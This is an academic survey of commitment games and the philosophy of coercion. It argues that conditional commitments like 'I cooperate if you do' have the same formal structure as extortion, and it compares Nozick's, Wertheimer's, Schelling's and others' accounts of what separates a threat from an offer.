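The theorem so far assumes that both players know all the payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends it to games in which each player knows something the others don't and makes commitments after learning it. The bargains that commitments can support must then meet a third condition, incentive compatibility, which means that no player would gain from being treated as though their private information were different. An agreement that gives more territory to a country with a strong army fails this condition if a weak country could claim to be strong.

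*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) removes this condition by adding devices that reveal verifiable private information only to players who have made the right commitment. The paper's main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

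Suppose, for example, that the whole territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.2. If country 1 thinks the probability that country 2 is strong is below two-thirds, its best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country 2 accepts. A strong country 2 rejects the offer, and the resulting war leaves both sides worse off than a settlement could.

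Country 2 could invite inspectors to verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 would then attack. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. With a conditional device, country 2 can admit them if and only if country 1 commits to offering 0.7 and to leaving the weak point alone. Country 1 then gets 0.3 and country 2 gets 0.7, compared with 0.2 and 0.6 from war.

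If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it wouldn't need the conditional device. A strong country would always prove its strength, because country 1 would conclude that any country refusing to do so was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems may often lack this option, since showing another party a neural network's source code or parameters could reveal exploitable information beyond what that party needed to know.

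Commitments can also carry information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be at either of two players' homes or at a third place, and it takes both players to dig it up. Each knows only whether it is at their own home. If they can't communicate, they meet at the right place at most two times in three. But they can always meet there if each can commit to either a "stubborn" or a "flexible" device. The stubborn device keeps its player at home. The flexible device sends its player to the other's home if the other's device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise.

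These extensions show that commitments can overcome obstacles to agreement other than a lack of trust, but they don't narrow down the terms. In the territorial dispute, any settlement that gives a strong country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both countries at least as well off as war does.

### Which bargain will the players reach?

The title *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* overstates the theorem in the draft. The theorem shows that players with the right commitment devices can reach an efficient outcome and have no reason to leave it. The same is true of many inefficient outcomes, including mutual defection, and of every lopsided bargain, so the theorem gives no reason to expect payoffs of 3 each rather than 4.2 and 1.2.

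Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require much coordination because there are so many. They compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. If Row picks the contract that gives Row 4.2 and Column picks the mirror image, the contracts don't match and both get 1. Each has refused a beneficial exchange by holding out for a better one.

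Their answer is that people talk before they sign. Two people in the same office will probably sign the same contract, even if nothing they say beforehand is binding. That is plausible, but it explains how they avoid signing different contracts, not how they choose between an even one and an uneven one. If Row convinces Column that Row will sign only the 4.2 contract, Column's best reply is to sign it too.

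The lopsided bargain is a mild success for both players if the default outcome is the right comparison, since Column still gets 1.2 instead of 1. But Column would have got 3 if Row's device could only match Column's action. Letting Row commit to a probability instead lowered Column's expected payoff by 1.8 and raised Row's by only 1.2. Whether conditional commitments help cooperation therefore depends on which ones people will make, and a proof that good ones exist doesn't establish that.

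The order in which players commit often decides who gets the better terms. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) describes two people choosing between boxing and a concert. Going to boxing together is worth 3 to the first and 1 to the second, going to the concert together is worth 1 and 3, and going separately is worth nothing to either. Whoever commits first chooses their favourite, and the other follows.

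### Protocols that guarantee efficiency

One way to narrow the set of enforceable bargains is to restrict how players make commitments. Kalai and colleagues suggested looking for commitment devices that support only Pareto-efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off.

Xiong takes up the first half of that suggestion in a draft marked preliminary. A planner knows neither the payoffs nor the details of the game, but can enforce a procedure for making commitments. In each round, the players take turns announcing what they would commit to, then vote in turn on the whole package. If everyone accepts, the package binds them; otherwise, they start another round. If they reach no agreement within a fixed number of rounds, they play the original game without commitments.

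With enough rounds, this always leads to an efficient outcome in games where players move one at a time and see each other's moves, as long as no player is indifferent between outcomes that differ for someone else. Adding a round before the others can't hurt anyone, because any player can veto its package and get what the remaining rounds would bring. If those rounds would lead to an inefficient outcome, some package is better for everyone, and Xiong shows that the extra round makes every player strictly better off. In a game with finitely many outcomes, these improvements must eventually stop, which can happen only at an efficient outcome.

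The vetoes also guarantee each player at least the payoff from the default outcome, because a player can get that outcome by objecting in every round. This protects players better than the commitment folk theorem, which guarantees them only their minmax payoff. The protection is weaker in Xiong's extension of the full guarantee to games with simultaneous moves, because players who never agree get an outcome worse than any in the game.

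Efficiency doesn't rule out a lopsided bargain. The bargain that gives Row 4.2 and Column 1.2 is Pareto efficient, because Column can get more only if Row cooperates more often, which lowers Row's payoff. Choosing the bargain with the largest total payoff would exclude it, since its total is 5.4 and the largest is 6. But that rule wouldn't exclude lopsided bargains in fight-or-relinquish, where the payoffs 5 and 5, 8 and 2, and 2 and 8 all add up to 10.

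Xiong's procedure can lead to a lopsided bargain. Suppose Column decides whether to trust Row. Without trust, each gets 1. If Column trusts Row, Row chooses among an even split worth 3 to each, an uneven split worth 4.2 to Row and 1.2 to Column, and betrayal, which gives Row 5 and Column 0. By default Row would betray Column, so Column doesn't trust Row. In the last round of negotiation, Column would veto a package that included betrayal but would accept the uneven split, because 1.2 is more than 1. Row therefore announces the uneven split. In every earlier round Row can veto the even split and wait, so adding more rounds doesn't help Column.

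A related procedure can leave one player worse off than by default. Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Sequential Commitment Games*, consider a mediator who asks players to commit, in a set order, to what they will do at each decision point. They prove that when two players move in turn, having them commit to later decisions before earlier ones always leads to an efficient outcome. With four or more players, some games have no order that guarantees efficiency.

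One of their own examples shows what an efficient outcome can look like. Player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then chooses between two outcomes:

| Player 1 goes | Player 2's first option | Player 2's second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Without commitments, player 2 would choose a payoff of 4 over 3 after left and 2 over 0 after right, so player 1 goes right and both get 2. Under an order that guarantees efficiency, player 2 commits first and can promise the outcome (1, 4) after left and (0, 0) after right. Player 1 then goes left and gets 1. This result is efficient because no other outcome is better for both players, but player 1 gets only half of what they would get without commitments.

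### Rules that aim at fairness

If efficiency isn't enough, a designer can build fairness into the procedure. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) does this for two agents. The first agent proposes a set of outcomes. The second either picks one of them or proposes another set at least as large, from which the first must choose. If the first agent offers only a few personal favourites, the second can reply with an equally small set of their own. This gives the first agent a reason to be generous, and the paper proves that in equilibrium the two agents arrive at a compromise. The fairness comes from the rule about the size of the second set, which somebody has to impose on both agents. An agent who could get 4.2 by committing alone would have little reason to accept it.

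Fair terms can also emerge if the parties bargain repeatedly. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies players who can commit to a demand at a cost. If they bargain only once, any player who commits demands the entire surplus. If they bargain repeatedly and past agreements shape the status quo for the next negotiation, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding half in almost every period. This again proves only that fair equilibria exist. It also requires patient players, a small cost of commitment and repeated bargaining, so agents who meet only once can't rely on it.

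## Does "I punish unless you pay" have the same form?

Formally, a conditional commitment is a function, meaning a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. The inputs are the actions open to the other party, and the outputs are one's own actions. Bastianello and Ismail define their conditional strategies this way. The same object appears in "reverse Stackelberg" games, in which, as *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) describes them, a leader gives a follower a mapping from the follower's actions to the leader's. "I cooperate if you do" and "I punish unless you pay" are both functions of this kind:

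| | Response if the other party complies | Response if the other party refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **"I cooperate if you do"** | Cooperate | Defect |
| **"I punish unless you pay"** | Leave alone | Punish |

With two actions on each side, there are only four functions from one side's action to the other's response. Two give the same response to both actions, so they are unconditional. The other two are conditional, and swapping the names of the responses turns one into the other. The strong version of the proposal, that the conditional form excludes threats, is therefore false wherever punishment is a possible action.

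### Rewording a threat as a promise

Each sentence can be rewritten in the other's form. "I cooperate if you do" becomes "I will defect unless you cooperate", and "I punish unless you pay" becomes "If you pay, I will leave you alone."

The last sentence doesn't mention what happens after a refusal, but hearers infer it. The linguists van Rooij and Franke (2012) explain why in *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions*. A threat to punish someone for keeping his wallet works only if he expects to escape punishment by handing it over. A conditional threat therefore implies a promise, and by the same reasoning a conditional promise implies a threat. Participants in an experiment reported in *Understanding conditional promises and threats* also understood the two as complementary.

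English treats threats and promises differently when they are phrased with "or." "You will give me your wallet or I will punish you" is a normal threat. "You will not give me your wallet or I will reward you" is logically equivalent to "If you give me your wallet, I will reward you," so it should be a promise. But it sounds odd, and hearers tend to take the reward for some kind of punishment. Van Rooij and Franke attribute this to conversational strategy, because a speaker who wants to make a promise has better ways to do it. A filter for the word "or" might catch some threats, but a mugger could avoid it by asking the victim to "lend" the wallet and promising not to hurt anyone.

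Van Rooij and Franke distinguish promises from threats by whether the consequences are good or bad for the hearer. *If…* (2011), a chapter on how people classify conditional statements, starts from the point that promises, threats, advice and warnings all share the form "if P, then Q". A listener has to know something about P and Q to tell them apart.

### One algorithm for both

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give an algorithm for finding the best conditional commitment in a two-player game. One player commits first, and the other then chooses an action knowing how the first will respond. In plain words, the committing player does the following:

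1. Pick the outcome you like best, and commit to playing your part in it if the other player does the same.
2. For every other action they might take, commit to the response that gives them the least.
3. If none of those other actions would give them more than the outcome you picked, stop.
4. Otherwise, move to your next-best outcome and repeat.

Suppose Column uses this algorithm in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Column's favourite outcome is to defect while Row cooperates, which gives Column 5 and Row 0. But Row can get 1 by defecting, even if Column responds as harshly as possible, so the algorithm rejects this outcome. Column's next choice is mutual cooperation, which gives Row 3. This is more than the 1 Row can get by defecting, so the algorithm stops and returns "I cooperate if you do."

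Harrenstein and colleagues also consider this game, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Left is better for Column whatever Row does, and Row's best reply to left is top. The default outcome is therefore 2 each.

Column's favourite outcome is bottom-left, where Column gets 3 and Row gets 1. Column commits to playing left if Row plays bottom. If Row plays top, Column's harshest response is playing right, which leaves Row with 0. Since 0 is less than 1, the algorithm stops at the first attempt. Row now chooses between 0 and 1, plays bottom, and gets half of the default payoff.

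The same four steps produce both the textbook example of cooperation and a plain case of coercion. Column is equally selfish in both games, and only the payoffs differ.

Harrenstein and colleagues interpret such a commitment as one promise and a number of threats. The promise is the response to the action that the committing player wants, and the threats are the responses to all the other actions. On this interpretation, "I cooperate if you do" contains the threat "I will defect if you defect," and a kidnapper's demand contains a promise to release the hostage.

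Their term "extortion" can mislead in the opposite direction from "cooperate". They apply it to any set of best commitments, each chosen in light of the earlier ones, even if everyone gains. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore counts as an extortion. They show that every conditional commitment of this kind has a part meant to deter, but not that the deterrent is worse than the default outcome.

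The two games do differ in which part of the commitment needs a device to be credible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column would defect against a defector anyway, but needs a device to make the promise to cooperate credible. In the other game, Column would play left after bottom anyway, so, as Harrenstein and colleagues point out, no additional promise is necessary. Column needs the device for the threat to play right after top, which gives Column 0 instead of 2. A rule based on this difference, under which devices should bind agents only to their promises, would still allow the ransomware attacker's commitment to restore files.

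### How far below the default outcome?

Column's gain in this game depends on what kind of commitment Column can make. The table shows the best that Column can get, or come arbitrarily close to, with each kind:

| What Column can commit to | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| One action, whatever Row does | 2 | 2 |
| A fixed probability of each action, whatever Row does | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A response to Row's device, with Row free not to commit | 1.5 | 2.5 |
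| A response to Row's action | 1 | 3 |

Column gains nothing by committing to a single action. Committing to left leaves the default outcome unchanged, and committing to right lets Row play bottom and get 3.

Column can do better with an unconditional commitment to randomize. If Column plays left with probability *q*, Row expects 2*q* from top and 3 − 2*q* from bottom. Both are 1.5 at *q* = 3/4, and Row prefers bottom if *q* is slightly lower. Column then expects almost 2.5, the limit that Harrenstein and colleagues report for unconditional commitments in this game. So even an unconditional commitment can push Row below the default payoff.

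The voluntary devices described by Kalai and colleagues allow Column the same 2.5. Row's minmax payoff is 1.5, because Column can hold Row to that by playing left three quarters of the time. Their commitment folk theorem therefore covers an agreement in which Column always plays left and a coin toss decides whether Row plays top or bottom, which gives Row 1.5 and Column 2.5. If Row refuses to sign, Column's device plays left only three quarters of the time, so Row expects 1.5 whether or not it signs.

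Column can punish Row more harshly when he can respond to Row's action, because he can choose a different response to each one. He answers top with right, which leaves Row with 0, and bottom with left, which leaves Row with 1. Row can therefore secure at most 1, by playing bottom. Under Bastianello and Ismail's rules, where players also condition on actions, Row's payoff is at least 1.

Column can't tailor the punishment to Row's action if that action is hidden. Playing right hurts Row after top but gives Row 3 after bottom, and Row can privately toss a fair coin to choose between top and bottom and expect 1.5 whether Column plays left or right. The privacy that Kalai and colleagues require of "voluntary" devices therefore prevents only half of the loss that the harshest commitment would impose on Row.

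None of these commitments creates any value. The payoffs add up to 4 in three of the four cells, including the default, and to 0 in the fourth, so anything Column gains comes from Row. The result is still Pareto efficient. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that every game has Pareto-efficient extortions, so showing that conditional commitments can lead to efficient outcomes doesn't show that they favour cooperation.

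### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma hides the problem

Researchers often introduce conditional commitments with the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, for instance, uses it to explain what they add to unconditional ones. Three quantities that can differ in other games are all equal in this one:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Harrenstein and colleagues' game |
|---|---|---|
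| Row's default payoff | 1 | 2 |
| Row's minmax payoff | 1 | 1.5 |
| What Row can secure if Column responds to Row's action | 1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the default outcome is already the worst that either player can impose on the other. Neither player can use an otherwise clause to threaten anything worse, so Row will never accept a commitment that leaves Row below the default payoff. Row is protected by the lack of more harmful actions in the game, not by the form of the commitment.

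Row loses this protection if Column can destroy Row's property. Suppose Column can burn down Row's barn, which gives Row −10 and Column −1 whatever Row does. The default outcome is still mutual defection, but the algorithm now stops at its first attempt, in which Column commits to defecting if Row cooperates and burning the barn if Row defects. Row cooperates and gets 0, which is less than the default payoff of 1, while Column gets 5. Column could still have committed to "I cooperate if you do" but would have got only 3.

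Burning the barn would hurt Column, but this doesn't discourage Column from threatening it, because Column doesn't expect to have to do it. Van Rooij and Franke cite the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people lose more from making a threat when it fails, and more from making a promise when it succeeds. If commitments are perfectly binding and the other party knows it, a person can lose nothing by making a threat, even if carrying it out would do them extreme harm.

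Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give an extreme example in which one player has a coin and may give it to another, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin, because nobody would destroy the world over it. If the other player can commit to triggering annihilation unless they get the coin, the owner hands it over. The paper's method for finding what a player can gain by threats checks only whether some available outcome is worse for the victim, not how bad that outcome is for the player making the threat.

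Real commitment devices sometimes fail and victims sometimes refuse, so actual extortionists have more reason to hesitate. But better devices would make commitments less likely to go wrong, which would weaken that reason.

### What counts as cooperating?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate" clearly means the action that lowers one player's payoff, raises the other's, and leaves both better off if both take it. Other games may have no such action, so someone has to decide which action to call "cooperate."

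Column could use this freedom in the game where each player gets 2 by default. Suppose he labels Row's bottom move and his own left move "cooperation." His commitment to play left if Row plays bottom and right if Row plays top then becomes "I cooperate if you do, and otherwise I defect." A program that copied the other player's move under these labels would carry out the extortion. Similarly, a kidnapper can call paying the ransom and releasing the hostage "cooperation", and then promise to cooperate if the family does.

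Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a case that sounds even more peaceful. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. In the imagined case, a prime minister announces that Britain will order no retaliation if its enemies order none, and will otherwise attack them pre-emptively. The offer not to retaliate could come from a disarmament treaty, but the enemies comply because of the threat to attack.

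These examples also weaken the claim that conditional commitments favour cooperation. The claim may be true in particular situations, but it can't be based on how often people describe their commitments as "I cooperate if you do", since an extortionist can use the same description.

### The advantage of committing first

Rock-paper-scissors shows how conditional commitments change the value of going first. A player who commits to rock loses to paper. But a player who can commit to paper against rock, scissors against paper and rock against scissors always wins.

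Harrenstein and colleagues prove that, with conditional commitments, committing first never hurts in a two-player game. If Row commits first, Row can aim for the same outcome that Column's best commitment would have produced, by promising to play Row's part in it and threatening the harshest response to anything else. This fails only if Column has an action that would give him more than that outcome whatever Row does. No such action exists, because Column could have done better by committing to it when he went first.

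In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the order in which players commit makes no difference if they commit only to definite actions, since both get 3 either way. In the game where Column can extort Row, each player gets 1 more by going first. Column gets 3 by committing first and 2 by committing second. If Row goes first, Row can promise top in response to left and threaten top in response to right, which would give Column 0. This secures Row the default payoff of 2 instead of 1. So a player who doesn't want to extort anyone may still want to commit early as a defence.

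The theorem assumes that commitments are absolutely binding and that the players make them in a fixed order. In another of Harrenstein and colleagues' games, Row wants to commit to one action and Column to another. If both commit before either has convinced the other, both get 0.

The result also fails with three players. Harrenstein and colleagues give an example in which Row and a third player have identical interests, but only Row can threaten Column effectively. If the third player commits first, Column second and Row last, the two allies get 1 each and Column gets 2. If Row commits first and the third player last, Row can force Column to accept an outcome that gives the allies 2 each. The third player therefore does better by letting the ally with the stronger threat commit first.

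### Content instead of grammar

A defender of conditional commitments could accept all this and still argue that "I cooperate if you do" is worth promoting because of its content, not its grammar. It asks for something that leaves both parties better off, and if the other party refuses, the result is what would have happened anyway. A kidnapper's demand has neither feature. This test allows the commitment to match cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It rules out the threat to burn the barn. It also rules out Column's threat to play right, because carrying it out would leave Row with 0 instead of 2.

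This is a good reply, and it fits what most people mean when they praise such commitments. But if it is right, a commitment is safe because of its content, not because it is conditional. Someone then has to specify which content is acceptable and prevent commitment devices from enforcing the rest.

An inspector who saw only a commitment's code couldn't tell whether it would extort the other player. The program that copies the other player's move is harmless in the Prisoner's Dilemma but extorts Row under the labels Column chose above. The inspector would also need to know the payoffs and what would have happened without the commitment.

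Even an otherwise clause that offers the other party money can be used for extortion. In an example from *Game Manipulators* (2023), an outsider asks Row for a fee of 3 euros and commits to *giving* Row 2 euros for playing T if Row doesn't pay the fee. Without the outsider, Row would play B, which is better than T by 1 whatever Column does, and Column would respond with R. If Row declines, the gift makes T better than B, and Column foresees this and switches from R to L. Row then gains 2 from the gift but loses 5 from Column's switch and 1 from playing T, for a net loss of 4. The fee is only 3, so Row pays it, and the outsider never has to hand over the gift. An inspector could see that the gift is a threat only by working out how everyone would react to the commitment.

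Landis and Schwartzbach study which games resist this problem. They call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if giving the players the power to commit, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They compare two escrow mechanisms, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, and find that only one is resilient. In the other, a seller can use a binding program to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, which makes the buyer lose a deposit.

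Choosing the resilient mechanism would protect the buyer without anyone classifying the seller's commitments. But resilience rules out helpful changes as well as harmful ones, so the Prisoner's Dilemma fails the test because commitments can improve its outcome. Checking for resilience is also computationally intractable in general, although Landis and Schwartzbach give an efficient method for two-player games where the players take turns and see every move.

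## If the form does not mark a threat, what does?

Anyone who wants a commitment device to enforce trades but not extortion needs a way to tell the two apart by their content. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry credits that essay with shaping almost all later analytic work on coercion. In one of the entry's examples, either a robber in an alley or a company selling a life-saving drug could say "Your money or your life".

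Nozick held, roughly, that P coerces Q when P wants to stop Q from doing something and credibly tells Q that P will respond in a way that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it. Q must also refrain at least partly to avoid that response. This excludes physical force and threats that the target defies. But a shopkeeper who keeps the goods unless the customer pays also makes one choice less attractive than another, so something more has to separate coercion from trade.

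### Worse off than what?

Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline situation. A threat makes its recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer doesn't. Every conditional proposal has two branches, and the encyclopedia's version of the test applies to the one the recipient likes less. In a commitment that gives the recipient a reason to comply, that branch is the otherwise clause.

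A robber is making a threat because a passer-by who refuses gets hurt, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep their wallets. A customer who refuses to pay for a holiday gets no holiday, as is normal for people who don't pay, so the travel agent is making an offer. By the same test, "Do this and I'll pay you, but refuse and I'll hurt you" is still a threat, however large the payment, because refusing leaves the recipient worse off than normal.

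Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can refer to what people predict or to what they have a right to expect. In *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. The two baselines give the same result for the robber, but different results in two of Nozick's examples.

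In one example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, regardless of the slave's behaviour. One day he promises to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, since the slave would otherwise expect a beating. But nobody should beat the slave at all, so it is a threat relative to the moral baseline, which is surely the better description.

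In Nozick's other example, a man in a boat finds a swimmer drowning far from shore and will rescue him only if he promises to pay a large sum. This seems to be an offer when compared with no boat coming, since the swimmer would then have drowned. But people with boats ought to rescue drowning swimmers, and compared with that rescue, the proposal is a threat to let him die. Even the statistical baseline is ambiguous here, because most people who came across a drowning swimmer would save him without charge.

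The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative, which the ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026) calls the "subtraction baseline", takes away the proposer's own contribution. The slave owner makes a threat because there would be no beating without him, while the boatman makes an offer because the swimmer would drown without him. Subtraction gives the right answer about the slave without appealing to rights, but it treats the boatman as a benefactor.

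When the two baselines disagree, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave and the swimmer both prefer the moral baseline, so both face threats. Michael Gorr objected that if preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But people can prefer almost any baseline. Customers would prefer free electricity, and against that baseline, a company that cuts off people who don't pay is making a threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr accepted a similar result. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to stop for a fee, Gorr counts the proposal as coercive.

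In a game, the default outcome is a kind of statistical baseline, so the slave owner case is a problem for it too. Suppose Column enjoys breaking Row's windows and does so by default, gaining 1 while Row loses 5. If Column commits to stopping for a payment of 4 and Row pays, Row is 1 better off than by default and Column is 3 better off. This protection racket therefore counts as a mutually beneficial trade when judged by the default outcome.

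### What the other party has a right to

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* is the best-known defence of the moral baseline. He holds that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener illustrates this second condition with someone who threatens to trample your flowers unless you kill a person, which is wrongful but doesn't entitle you to kill anyone.

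The moral baseline works best in cases where the harm is the same but its justification differs. An employer can say "Do your job or I'll fire you" or "Sleep with me or I'll fire you." Losing the job might harm the employee equally in both cases. On Wertheimer's view, only the second demand is coercive, because an employer may dismiss people for neglecting their work but not for refusing sex.

Blackmail is a harder case for this view. In Kiener's example, a person threatens to report someone's crimes to the police unless the criminal joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is permissible, and criminals have no right to other people's silence, so refusing leaves the criminal no worse off than they ought to be. Some defenders of moral baselines reply that a proposal can also be illegitimate because it unduly connects a permissible act to a demand. This gives the right answer about blackmail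 but leaves open which connections are undue.

People who threaten each other also tend to disagree about rights. If two countries claim the same territory, each can describe its own ultimatum as a defence of what it owns and the other's as extortion. Under a moral baseline, which country is right depends on who owns the territory, and that is what they disagree about.

A baseline also has to refer to a particular time. A ransomware hacker's promise to restore files looks like an offer if the baseline dates from after the attack. David Zimmerman suggested a way to handle such cases without appealing to rights. He imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on, while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman compared the job with what the person could have had without the employer's interference, which might be a better life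 on the mainland. The same test would compare the hacker's promise with a situation in which the victim still had its files.

The encyclopedia questions whether the job offer itself coerces anyone, since the ban on boats is what traps the islander. This is a serious difficulty for commitment devices, because an inspector could read every line of the wage contract and find nothing wrong if the employer had already done the coercive part without a contract.

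### An act one would rather not perform

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, defined threats by the threatener's incentives rather than by rights. In his definition, a person makes a threat by asserting that, in some contingency, they will do something they would plainly prefer not to do if the contingency arose. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot him is making a threat. If he says he will call the police, he is only describing what he would want to do anyway, and Schelling suggests calling this a "warning".

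Someone who gives a warning only has to convince the other party that it is true, whereas someone who makes a threat needs a commitment device. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay about rivalry between states with advanced AI, gives a military example. "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning. A promise to use nuclear weapons if an ally is attacked is a threat, because carrying it out might harm the state that made it so much that others wouldn't believe it.

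Under Schelling's definition, "I cooperate if you do, and otherwise I defect" contains no threat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting is the best reply to a defector. Burning down Row's barn is a threat because it would cost Column something. But people would also often prefer not to keep their promises when the time comes. One of Schelling's games shows both in a single commitment. Column moves first, Row sees the move and responds, and Row's payoff stands first in each cell:

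| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without commitments, Row would answer left with top and right with bottom. Column therefore plays left and gets 5, while Row gets 2. If Row instead commits to answering left with bottom and right with top, Column gets 1 from left and 4 from right, so Column plays right and both get 4.

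Row would rather not carry out either part of this commitment. Each lowers Row's payoff by 1, but playing bottom after left lowers Column's payoff by 4, while playing top after right raises it by 4. Schelling points out that the threat wouldn't work alone. If Row threatened to play bottom after left but promised nothing after right, Column would get 1 from left and 0 from right, and would stay with left.

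Payoffs distinguish a threat from a promise or a warning. The committing party's free response to an action by the other party is the response it would choose if it had made no commitment. A commitment contains a threat if the response it requires is worse for both parties than the free response. It contains a promise if the required response is worse for the committing party but better for the other. It contains only a warning if it requires the free response. Schelling concluded that "threat" and "promise" are probably best treated as names for different aspects of the same tactic, and that in simple cases the second party's interest distinguishes them.

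Klein and O'Flaherty (1993), in *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats*, formalised some of Schelling's ideas. *Credible Threats* (2025) notes that their model assumes that the threatener can commit, whereas its own theory explains threats by anger and frustration. This omission is substantial for human quarrels but matters much less for binding programs and contracts, which provide the power to commit that the model assumes.

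Schelling's definition works least well for people who want to do harm. A kidnapper may be safer with the hostage dead, since a dead hostage can't identify him. "Pay or I'll kill her" then only warns the family of what he would prefer to do and promises to let her go if they pay. The slave owner who enjoys beatings is also giving a warning. The definition is therefore less likely to count a demand as a threat when the extortionist is more vicious.

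Reputation has a similar effect. A gang that spares one shopkeeper who refuses to pay may lose payments from all the others, so it has good reason to carry out its punishments. Its demands could begin as threats and become warnings once the business is established. Schelling notes that even a single commitment changes a person's incentives, so announcing it afterwards is in effect a warning. Classifying a commitment by his definition therefore requires looking at the person's incentives before they made it.

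The definition also covers many threats that most people would want to keep. Schelling includes most of organised society's threats to prosecute crimes. His theory was meant to explain how threats work, not which ones are wrong, so this is a problem only for people who want to use the definition to filter out wrongful threats.

### Harm done only to influence someone

Schelling retells part of Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure* in which Angelo holds a prisoner he intends to execute. Angelo could torture the man but has no reason to. The prisoner's sister then comes to plead for him, and Angelo demands sex from her. When she refuses, he threatens to torture her brother. Torture is useful to Angelo only as a threat, and he can threaten it only because the sister has made herself available to hear it.

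In online discussions of decision theory, people often define a threat as a harm that someone would do only to influence the target. Grant Lamond has developed a similar view in academic philosophy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the coercer tries to change what someone does through pressure that comes from an intention to set back that person's interests. The harm is essential to the definition. Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that a threat aims to change the conditions under which someone makes a decision, but an offer can have that aim too.

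One way to apply the purpose test is to imagine that the target can't respond, and ask whether the harm would still happen. Suppose a factory pollutes a river because cleaning its waste is expensive, and it offers to stop if the people downstream pay for a filter. It would pollute the river even if nobody lived there, so the offer isn't a threat. If the owner adds a foul-smelling dye to the water just so he can charge people to remove it, he is making a threat.

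Unlike Schelling's definition, the purpose test can cover a whole plan, not just its last step. A kidnapper may prefer to kill the hostage once he has her, but he wouldn't have taken her if he thought nobody would pay. A ransomware attacker loses nothing by keeping the decryption key, so he has no preference against withholding it, but he encrypted the files only to get a ransom. Both are threats under the purpose test.

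The purpose test gives a much less attractive verdict on the slave owner. Nozick specified that the beatings had nothing to do with the slave's behaviour, so they would continue even if the slave could do nothing to prevent them. Under the test, the owner is not making a threat when he offers to skip a beating in exchange for a task. A defender of the test could say that the wrong lies in the slavery and the beatings rather than in the proposal. That is partly right, but the slave still performs the task to escape a beating from the person who set it.

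Under this test, ordinary business can also count as a threat. A software company can make another copy of its program for almost nothing, and it withholds copies from people who don't pay mainly to make them pay. If customers couldn't respond to this pressure, the company would have little reason to withhold the program. Arguing that withholding a product isn't a harm requires a baseline that separates harming someone from failing to benefit them, so the purpose test doesn't avoid the dispute over baselines.

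### Enforcement, bargaining power and pressure

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, thinks that philosophers since Nozick have concentrated too much on pressure and threats. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he contrasts accounts based on how the target's situation changes with accounts, including his own, based on what the coercer does. For Anderson, coercion is the use of an ability to enforce one's decisions about what other people will do, typically through force, violence or the threat of either. The coercer may create the necessary difference in power, for example by taking up arms, or rely on an existing one, as a police officer does.

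This approach explains why criminal law is coercive even when nobody can say which crimes it has prevented, and why locking someone in a cell and threatening to shoot them if they leave seem closely related. But a blackmailer who threatens to publish somebody's letters may be incapable of violence, and so is an AI agent that can only trade or refuse to trade. The approach must either exclude such cases or use a broader idea of power.

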